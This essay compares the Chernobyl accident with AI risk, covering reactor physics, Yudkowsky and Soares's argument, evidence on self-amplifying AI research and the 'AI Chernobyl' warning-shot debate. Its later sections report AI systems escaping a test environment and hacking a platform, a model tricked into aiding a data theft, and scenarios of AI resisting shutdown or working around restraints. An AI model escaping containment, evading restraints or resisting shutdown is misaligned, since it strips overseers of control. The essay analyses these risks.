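# Chernobyl as a comparison for the risks of artificial intelligence

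## The Chernobyl accident and how a chain reaction runs away

The Chernobyl disaster destroyed a nuclear reactor at a power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as an example of a process with very little room between working and exploding, and as a safety standard for judging AI companies. Others cite it as a model for a "warning shot", a disaster short of human extinction that might lead people to act against a greater danger.

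### Neutrons and the multiplication factor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. This is a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1, because each generation has k times as many fissions as the one before. Operators adjust k by sliding control rods, which absorb neutrons, in and out of the core.

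The speed of growth also depends on how long a generation lasts. In the European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics*, a simplified model of the Chernobyl accident, a neutron lives for about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a factor of only 1.001 per generation would multiply the power by 2.7 every second, far too fast for anyone to control.

Delayed neutrons make control possible. For uranium-235, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come from the radioactive decay of the fission fragments, seconds to minutes after the split. With a typical delay of ten seconds, they lengthen the average generation from 0.001 seconds to about 0.066 seconds. At the same multiplication factor of 1.001, the power then takes about 45 seconds to double.

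The delay slows the reaction only as long as the reaction needs these late neutrons to sustain itself. The other 99.35 percent are prompt neutrons, which appear at once and on their own multiply by 0.9935 times k. That product reaches 1 when k is about 1.0065, a state physicists call prompt criticality. Beyond it, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons. If k were one percentage point above this threshold, power would rise about 20,000-fold in a second unless something slowed the reaction.

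### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of 45,000 graphite blocks and some 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium dioxide under the stands of a university stadium. The figures come from *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi ordered his team to pull out another twelve inches of a control rod, a wooden plank with a cadmium sheet nailed to it, and predicted that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off.

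The multiplication factor in Fermi's pile was about 1.0006. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings increased it roughly 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down.

At a factor of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,156 generations, so two minutes per doubling implies an average generation of a tenth of a second. Only delayed neutrons can make the average that long. If all the neutrons had been prompt, with a lifetime of a thousandth of a second, each doubling would have taken little more than one second. Fermi had gone less than a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality (0.06 percent out of 0.65 percent). Yudkowsky and Soares credit his understanding for the safe outcome because he stayed that far below the threshold and knew where it was.

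Fermi also ran the pile at very low power. In a reactor that produces useful amounts of electricity, heat changes the multiplication factor, and the reactor's stability depends a good deal on whether the heat raises or lowers it.

### The reactor at Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design that produced 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power. Nave's *Critical events in the disaster* likens the design to Fermi's pile. Both used graphite as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. In the RBMK, ordinary water flowed through about 1,660 channels in the graphite and carried the heat away. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactors combine a graphite moderator with water cooling.

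Water slows neutrons but also absorbs some of them. In most water-cooled reactors the water is the moderator, so the reaction weakens when it boils away, which is negative feedback. In an RBMK the graphite keeps slowing neutrons even when the channels have no water, and the water acts mainly as an absorber. When the water turns to steam, more neutrons survive to cause fissions, and the extra heat produces more steam. The void coefficient measures how strongly steam bubbles, or "voids", affect the reaction, and a positive coefficient means positive feedback.

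*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) shows how strongly a loss of cooling water could affect the reaction. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote this standard account of the accident for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which published it. Losing all the cooling water would have weakened the reaction in a reactor with fresh fuel, but with partly burnt fuel in normal running it would have raised the multiplication factor by four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction. A rise equal to that fraction is enough for prompt criticality. The designers' calculations had wrongly predicted that a reactor without water would shut itself down.

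Plutonium had also narrowed the margin for controlling the reactor. As a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239, which releases about 0.2 percent of its neutrons late, a smaller share than uranium does. In a light-water reactor, a different type from Chernobyl's, the average share falls from 0.70 to 0.55 percent as plutonium builds up, according to the training text *Delayed Neutron Fractions For Various Fuels*.

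The IAEA's figures give a rough value for the RBMK's delayed neutron fraction. With fresh fuel, complete loss of water changes the multiplication factor by about 0.013, or twice the delayed fraction, which makes that fraction 0.65 percent. With partly burnt fuel, the change is 0.020 to 0.025, or four to five times the fraction, which makes it 0.5 percent. *On the possible physical mechanism of Chernobyl catastrophe*, which rejects the official explanation of the accident, puts the value just before the explosion at 0.45 percent. About 0.5 percent is therefore a better estimate for Chernobyl than the usual 0.65 percent.

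### The night of the accident

A safety test led to the accident. If the station lost its power supply, the pumps that cooled the core would stop. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning from momentum, could generate enough electricity to keep some of the pumps running briefly. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without this test.

Operators began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April, and before four in the morning the reactor was at half output. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test. They resumed lowering the power at 23:10. The test was to run at 700 megawatts of heat, but at 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch from one automatic control system to another, the power collapsed from about 500 megawatts to 30.

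At such low power, xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons, became a serious obstacle. It forms from the decay of iodine, a fission product. In steady running, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. After a sharp drop in power, the iodine keeps decaying but far fewer neutrons remove the xenon, so the gas builds up and suppresses the reaction. To overcome this "xenon poisoning", the operators pulled out more control rods. By 01:03 they had raised the power to 200 megawatts. They could not raise it further and decided to run the test at that level.

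In doing so they broke the rule on the control-rod reserve. This reserve, which the IAEA calls the operating reactivity margin, was the rod capacity still inside the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. The reactor had 211 rods. The rules required a reserve of 26 to 30 in steady running at full power, and the chief engineer had to approve anything below 26. At 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. Calculations after the accident put the reserve at six to eight just before the test.

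The operators probably did not know this figure. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time, and no alarm was linked to the result. The operators also misunderstood the rule, thinking the reserve was there only to keep the power even across a very large core. A low reserve also made the void coefficient more strongly positive and could disable the emergency shutdown.

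By now eight pumps were driving water through the core instead of the usual six, and the water entered only about 3°C below its boiling point. The core held little steam, but a small rise in power could produce a lot of it. At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the pumps slowed, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent. A Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, found no increase in power during this time. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

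The shutdown rods increased the reactor's power as they began to enter the core. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and when the rod was all the way out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger before the absorber arrived. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully. The Shteynberg commission reported that, with a reserve of seven rods, pressing the shutdown button would speed up the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

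Three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button, alarms signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. Uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter, which slows the chain reaction. According to the European Nuclear Society, this Doppler effect was too small at Chernobyl, and the fuel too slow to heat up, to stop the surge. In the commission's reconstruction, fuel in the lower part of the core broke apart and flashed the surrounding water into steam, which burst several channels. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels, but more than two had burst, and the pressure lifted the enclosure's 2,000-tonne cover, tore the other channels and jammed the control rods about halfway down. As the core lost its water, the void effect reached its full strength.

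In 1990 the heads of three Soviet nuclear institutes called the end of the accident a prompt neutron runaway. Nobody knows the peak power. Three Soviet computer models of the first seconds gave surges of about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds.

Steam and bursting fuel channels destroyed Unit 4, and the break-up of the core ended the chain reaction. This was not a nuclear-bomb explosion. A bomb needs nearly pure fissile material, while this reactor's fresh fuel contained only 2 percent uranium-235. A bomb also needs fast neutrons, with generations about a hundred thousand times shorter than in this reactor.

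### The revised verdict on the operators

Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the cause of the accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The agency's advisers, who had not heard about the flaw in the rods, found this plausible and repeated much of it in their first report, INSAG-1.

In 1992, INSAG-7 moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of oversight. Several of the supposed violations were not violations. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although the IAEA's advisers thought there should have been one. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system, which played no part in the explosion. Engineers had also discovered the rod effect in 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The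 chief design organisation told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but never imposed the limit.

The advisers still faulted the operators, who had broken the reserve rule and changed the test plan on the spot when the reactor did not behave as intended. With nearly all the control rods out of the core, it was doubtful that even well-designed rods could have shut the reactor down quickly.

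The advisers also conceded that the exact trigger may never be known, since a failed pump or a burst channel could have set off almost the same accident. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) denied their claim that the high flow of water had made it boil at the very bottom of the core. As the plant's former deputy chief engineer, he had an obvious interest in the question. But even if he was right, his objection concerns only one contributing condition, and the positive void coefficient and the faulty rods would still help explain the accident.

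### The human toll

Two workers died within hours, and acute radiation sickness killed 28 more people in the following months. Intense releases of radioactive material continued until the tenth day, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986 and later resettled some 220,000 more. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, writes that huge areas remain uninhabitable. The European Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Fact File*, a guide for journalists and the industry's press officers, counts fewer than 50 deaths directly attributed to radiation by mid-2005. Estimates of the eventual total are much higher and vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people,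 while Greenpeace in 2006 put the figure at about 93,000 across a much wider population. Much of the gap depends on how many people each estimate includes and whether very small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size. Counting cases cannot easily show which estimate is right, because a few thousand extra cancers spread over decades and many countries are hard to detect among the millions that would have occurred anyway.

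## Thin margins and self-amplification in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl to argue that people do not yet know how to safely build a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. They argue in their book that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", is about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend.

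### The premises

In one chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with three unforgiving kinds of engineering, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers often learn of a fault in a space probe only after launch. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction can grow faster than anyone can respond, and the margin for error may be small. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for cases its designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pose all these difficulties at once.

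The part of their case that bears on reactors comes down to five premises:

- AI development can amplify itself, because capable AI helps to build more capable AI.
- Once that happens, it moves faster than people can respond.
- The gap between a useful AI and a lethal one is narrow.
- Nobody knows where the threshold lies.
- Nobody can repair a failure, because a superintelligence that escapes control leaves no second try.

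The book illustrates the unknown threshold by comparing AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and no climber knows which rung that is.

Chernobyl illustrates the premises about self-amplification, speed and the narrow gap. Positive feedback drove the surge, the shutdown rods moved too slowly to stop it, and only about half a percent separated a steady reaction from prompt criticality. But events moved this fast only at the very end. The operators had almost an hour between the collapse in power and the explosion when they could have abandoned the test.

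The accident is a weaker example of an unknown threshold. Physicists had understood prompt criticality since 1942, but people at Chernobyl did not know how close their reactor was to it, because the designers had miscalculated the effect of losing the water and the operators could not see the current rod reserve. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that nobody has the theory needed to calculate a threshold for AI.

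Chernobyl is a counterexample to the premise that nobody can repair a failure. Engineers modified the other RBMK reactors after the accident, and the station went on producing electricity until 2000. The space probes fit the premise better, but losing one kills nobody. No past accident can establish the premise, so a reader who accepts it has to do so because of what a superintelligence could do.

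Clara Collier thinks the book does not support its argument well enough. In *More Was Possible*, she quotes the line "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" and replies that this holds only if AI leaps quickly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, people can learn from each system before they build the next. Yudkowsky has answered that the argument does not depend on a fast leap. He is right to the extent that even slow progress must at some point produce the first AI that could defeat humanity. But how useful earlier tests are depends a great deal on how closely that AI resembles the ones before it, and Kraus also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect it to differ so sharply.

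Kraus also warns that historical analogies can mislead in either direction. Nuclear weapons grew out of explosives that were already lethal, while AI has so far grown mostly out of fairly harmless chat assistants. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced" in a book that rushes through points that need explanation and uses too little recent evidence about AI. The complaint is partly about proportion. The reactor pages are useful for showing that a process can go from weak to useful to explosive within a very small range. But they cannot show that AI is such a process, and the reviewer is right to want evidence from AI for that claim.

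### Why Fermi was safe

Long before the book, Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile in the 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* to show how much depends on whether each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to slightly fewer or slightly more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky (2013) developed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using the multiplication factor k to represent the return on investing intelligence in better intelligence.

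If k is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky compared the most extreme case to prompt criticality. An AI in that state could improve itself over short periods, by rewriting its own software or taking over more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. The factories correspond to the delayed neutrons because they are the slow step that limits the pace of the whole process.

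In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky says he intended no argument by analogy and was only starting with a simple process before a more complicated one. The paper also notes that AI is harder to control than uranium, because an AI with goals might work around whatever its makers use to restrain it, while a heap of uranium bricks will not try to push a control rod back out. The Chernobyl comparison does not cover that danger, which the book addresses through its comparison with computer security.

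Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team pulled the last rod out in steps of six inches, and after each step the neutron level rose and then settled. A pile below criticality multiplies the neutrons from any steady source by 1 + k + k² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − k). At a k of 0.9 the level is ten times what the source alone would give, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times. Physicists can therefore measure how fast the level climbs as they add bricks, and work out at what point it will stop settling. Fermi could use the smaller piles to predict how the larger one would behave because he knew from theory what to measure.

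Without the theory, Fermi might have expected the level to settle again because it had settled after every earlier step. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in roughly that position. They write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

The same page has a short dialogue about a pile of bricks that nobody understands. Its two characters, Salviati and Simplicio, share their names with speakers in Galileo's dialogues. Salviati sees that the bricks jump in power when people bring them together, takes this as a sign of a self-reinforcing process, and warns that it may have an explosive mode. Simplicio objects that every such process runs into a limit. Salviati answers that a bullet's speed has a limit too, and bullets still pierce skin. Simplicio then says that scientists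 cannot agree where the danger begins, so there is no reason to stop. Salviati thinks the disagreement is a reason to worry more, because it shows that nobody understands the bricks well enough to add more.

Salviati wins both exchanges, because knowing that a limit exists does not show how high it is, and not knowing where a threshold lies is not evidence of safety. But Salviati starts with an advantage, because the bricks have already jumped in power and everyone in the dialogue has seen the reaction strengthen itself. Measurement is needed to establish whether AI development has done anything comparable.

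Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that Fermi's understanding might not have been enough. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test gave three times the expected yield, because physicists had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would play no part. They write that a similar surprise in 1942 could have left America with a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". Chernobyl's designers made a similar error. They knew far more reactor physics than Fermi had known in 1942 and still misjudged the effect of losing the water. If anything, that strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, since good theory did not prevent the mistake. Chernobyl also weakens the contrast between people who understand and people who do not, because Soviet engineers knew about the flaw in the control rods by 1983 and nobody fixed it.

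### Reactors that shut themselves down

The effect of heat on the reaction determines what happens after a reactor crosses a narrow margin. Operators of TRIGA research reactors, which the American company General Atomics developed in the 1950s, deliberately go past prompt criticality by shooting a control rod out of the core with compressed air. The power can rise to a thousand times its normal maximum, and it drops again a few hundredths of a second later without anyone touching the controls.

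The fuel does this by itself. It contains uranium mixed with zirconium hydride, and the hydrogen helps slow the neutrons. When the fuel heats up, so does the hydrogen, which immediately becomes worse at slowing neutrons, and the multiplication factor, k, falls. In typical TRIGA fuel, each degree of heating lowers k by about 0.0001. If the operators raise k to 0.007 above prompt criticality, 70 degrees of heating cancels the excess and the power peaks. In the simplest model, the fuel heats by about another 70 degrees while the power falls, and ends about 140 degrees hotter and undamaged.

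Negative feedback also has to be strong and fast enough to stop a surge. In 1961 three men died at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, after one of them lifted the central control rod too far by hand. Boiling weakened the reaction there, but the surge wrecked the core before boiling could stop it. At Chernobyl the Doppler effect slowed the reaction as the fuel heated, but the void effect sped it up by more. So a narrow margin is deadly when feedback beyond it is positive, or when negative feedback is too weak to stop the surge in time. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that one of these conditions holds for AI, and the half-percent figure for uranium does not show it.

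Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that engineers could build a TRIGA only because they understood neutrons, heat and hydrogen in detail, and that nobody understands AI well enough to design a brake of that kind into it. This is an inference, but they come close to saying it about reactors when they note, on the page about Fermi, that a builder has to know what he is doing to arrange a pile so that overheating slows it down. The reply is a good one for present AI systems. It also changes the argument, because it makes the narrow margin a danger that better understanding could remove rather than a fixed fact about the technology.

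*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes building safety into language models from the start of training. Developers usually train a model first to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its skills, and only then to behave well. The paper compares this second stage to "putting lipstick on a pig", because users can often get round it with a cleverly worded request. It also draws a parallel with Chernobyl. Early reactors had inherent weaknesses that separate safety devices kept in check, and the accident taught engineers that such devices can fail in exceptional conditions.

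They propose using existing models to rewrite the training text so that a new model meets good values from the first word. The new model would read the experiences of a single narrator rather than a loose collection of documents. The narrator would learn from teachers and relatives, starting with simple matters and going on to hard moral cases. They hope that skills and values would then be so entangled that nobody could remove the values and keep the skills.

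The lesson suits Chernobyl even better than Aydin and colleagues suggest, since the rods meant to stop the reaction briefly strengthened it. But engineers know how much each degree of heat slows the reaction in a TRIGA, and they have tested this by pulsing the reactor. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment and have no comparable number for how firmly a model would hold its values. The models that rewrite the text would also have learned their values in the way they criticise. Aydin and colleagues accept that the method may not solve alignment alone and could serve as one more layer of protection. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably expect less of it. They write that nobody can get the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping", and starting the training earlier does not answer that objection.

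### Whether AI progress amplifies itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop that would make AI progress resemble a chain reaction. AI systems that are good at research add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems that add to it further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this could speed up the growth of AI's abilities relative to safety research and society's capacity to respond. The two papers state the premises about self-amplification and speed in a form that people can partly test.

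The best-known measure of AI progress does double at regular intervals, like a chain reaction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. In the original version of the measure, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

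Steady doubling is not enough to determine a multiplication factor, however. In a pile with a k of 0.9, the reaction cannot sustain itself. If someone doubles an outside source of neutrons every two minutes, the neutron level in the pile will also double every two minutes, but it will collapse when the source is removed. Similarly, if companies kept doubling their spending on chips and staff, and AI ability rose in proportion to spending, that ability would double regularly without any feedback.

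*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the distinction precise with a model. Progress amplifies itself when the feedback from AI to research is stronger than the rate at which further research gets harder. Progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. It can also end if research becomes hard enough. Whether progress is speeding up because of AI is therefore a better test than the doubling itself.

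In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of the loop, the choice of experiments. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human's score on each problem with 2.3 times less computing time on average (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

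The final scores do not show this apparent acceleration. The models reached good answers much sooner, but their final results, measured without accounting for computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, checkable results and set the research question in advance, so the test does not cover choosing what to study.

METR's staff looked for the whole loop inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Their estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1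 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

If the estimate is right, AI is helping to drive its own progress, but a lot of extra work is producing a modest gain in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes about ten times as much labour. Ability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,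 labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

Needing ten times the labour to double the speed means the process is strongly damped. Cotra nevertheless thinks it could compound very quickly, because the same AI progress keeps adding to the labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure, writing that the loop "still could go either way". The loop requires better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research even when computing power is limited, and that research to produce better AI. Davidson finds the evidence for the first step much stronger than expected but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back the rest.

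AI companies may not recognise when their models cross an important threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The company chooses that threshold, and crossing it does not set off a runaway process. Still, the uncertainty about whether a model has crossed it resembles the situation of the Chernobyl operators, who had a limit for the rod reserve but no current reading of the reserve.

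Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the opposing case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to improve quickly but think that people and institutions will determine how fast it changes society, just as a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. Their argument is strong for the economy but weaker for the self-amplifying loop, because an AI company can use its own model in its own research without anything like a clinical trial.

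Their other argument, which applies directly to the loop, is that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The research group Epoch AI likewise found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

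If humans must still decide which problems deserve work, their pace limits the loop, much as delayed neutrons limit how fast a reactor's power can rise. People would then have time to respond, but only while the research still depended on them.

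## An AI Chernobyl as a warning shot

An "AI Chernobyl" would be a large public disaster caused by AI. Some people expect such a disaster to frighten governments into regulating AI before something worse happens. Others expect it to turn the public against AI and cripple the industry, so that a useful technology is lost.

### The people who predict one

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has several times described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell spoke of disasters that could kill thousands or millions of people. People might cause them using AI, or AI systems might cause them as a warning not to shut them down. The company head thought such a disaster was "the best we can hope for", because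 nothing else would bring regulation, and without regulation a much bigger disaster would follow. Russell told the story again in February 2026, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, adding that other chief executives privately wish they could stop.

The companies do not stop, because each would lose by stopping alone. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports that Russell calls this a prisoner's dilemma and says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would both stop if everyone else did. On this view, a disaster would help by making governments impose the agreement that the companies cannot reach by themselves.

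Nobody can check a private remark from an unnamed executive. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of talking about future catastrophe to distract from the harm their products already do. That suspicion fits public speeches better than an anonymous remark. Russell himself does not want to wait for a disaster, and in *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?* (2026) he treated reports of self-improving AI and autonomous cyberattacks as sufficient warning.

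Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Guardian that AI could cause a large-scale incident "this year or next" (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). He imagines an attack on power generation, by AI acting alone or on someone's orders, that brings down the electricity grid or the financial system for a long time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). People could recover from it, he said, and world leaders "other than Trump" would take notice. This disaster is much milder than Russell's. Hinton regards it as the lesser danger, since he also said there is "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

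*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, warns that one large disaster could destroy public trust in AI, stall innovation and leave the United States behind its rivals. It therefore calls plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute a self-inflicted wound. People who want to protect the AI industry can thus support some of the same precautions as those who fear for humanity.

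The Economist's briefing *Accelerate like hell* (2026) reports that AI bosses privately worry about a "Chernobyl moment", a deadly or ruinous disaster involving their technology. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, interprets this worry as a fear that AI would become publicly toxic, which goes slightly further than the briefing. He links it to a comparison by Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who thinks AI could fall out of favour, as airships did after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reports that Wooldridge blames this risk on commercial pressure to release AI tools before anyone fully understands their flaws.

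The AI industry has already lost much public support without a disaster. According to Fortune (2026), polls in September found that at least 71 percent of people opposed a data centre in their area, more than opposed nuclear plants. In another survey, 77 percent worried about rising electricity prices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the AI companies as "in full panic" about public hostility. But rules that satisfied people who object to their electricity bills might do nothing to protect them from superintelligence.

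### A disaster that people survive

The company head Russell describes is counting on four things happening. A disaster that humanity survives has to come before one that it does not. People have to blame AI for that disaster. They also have to conclude that more capable AI would be even more dangerous. Governments then have to adopt rules that work. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen only about a quarter of the time.

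Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this hope in *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website. They argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because it would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. They also do not expect harm to grow in proportion to ability, so they do not think an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would destroy a tenth of the planet.

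Even so, weaker AI can do serious damage, especially when an attacker uses it, so this is probably the least doubtful step in the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Researchers at CNAS called the incident "AI's warning shot".

A survivable disaster could still come too late to serve as a useful warning. A severe pandemic might occupy governments for years while AI companies continued their work. People could also get used to a run of small incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more competent escape attempt by an AI to be treated as old news until one succeeds.

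### Blame and the lesson people draw

A virus designed with AI could kill millions of people without turning anyone against AI. Scientists have not settled whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory, and a virus might show no sign that its makers had used AI. The best evidence could be an AI company's record of the makers' conversations with its model, if the company had kept the record and was willing to hand it over.

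Investigators have a better chance of detecting AI's role in a cyberattack. *Accelerate like hell* describes how thieves stole a huge collection of Mexican government records on taxpayers and voters. Nobody knows who the thieves were, but a security firm found that they had tricked Anthropic's Claude into finding and exploiting security weaknesses. So a blackout like the one Hinton describes would be easier to blame on AI than a pandemic would. But if a hostile state caused it, people might blame that state and demand more AI for their own defence.

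Armed forces can refuse to disclose their use of AI. Tangermann reports that after an American strike killed more than 160 people at an Iranian elementary school, the US military would not say whether it had used AI to plan the attack. When AI helps an army, its commanders and their rivals have a reason to want more of it.

Even if everyone blamed AI, they could disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the real problem was the terrorist, and that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say that a smarter AI would have noticed. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an accident. Whether they take the accident as a warning about superintelligence depends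 on what they already believe.

COVID-19 is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a missed warning. Some laboratories make viruses deadlier or more infectious in order to study them, and experts had worried before 2020 that one might escape. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that a laboratory escape caused the pandemic. They argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, which brings little benefit and involves few researchers. That work was still going on with few restrictions in August 2025, although they note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The example is strong because a ban would have required little sacrifice. Halting AI development would cost the companies and their investors far more, and they would fight harder to prevent it.

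People still disagree about the lessons of Chernobyl itself. Reason's *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026) blames the Soviet system. Even the IAEA's advisers revised their first verdict. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Italian voters turned against nuclear power in general, and a 1987 referendum led the country to close its plants and ban new ones.

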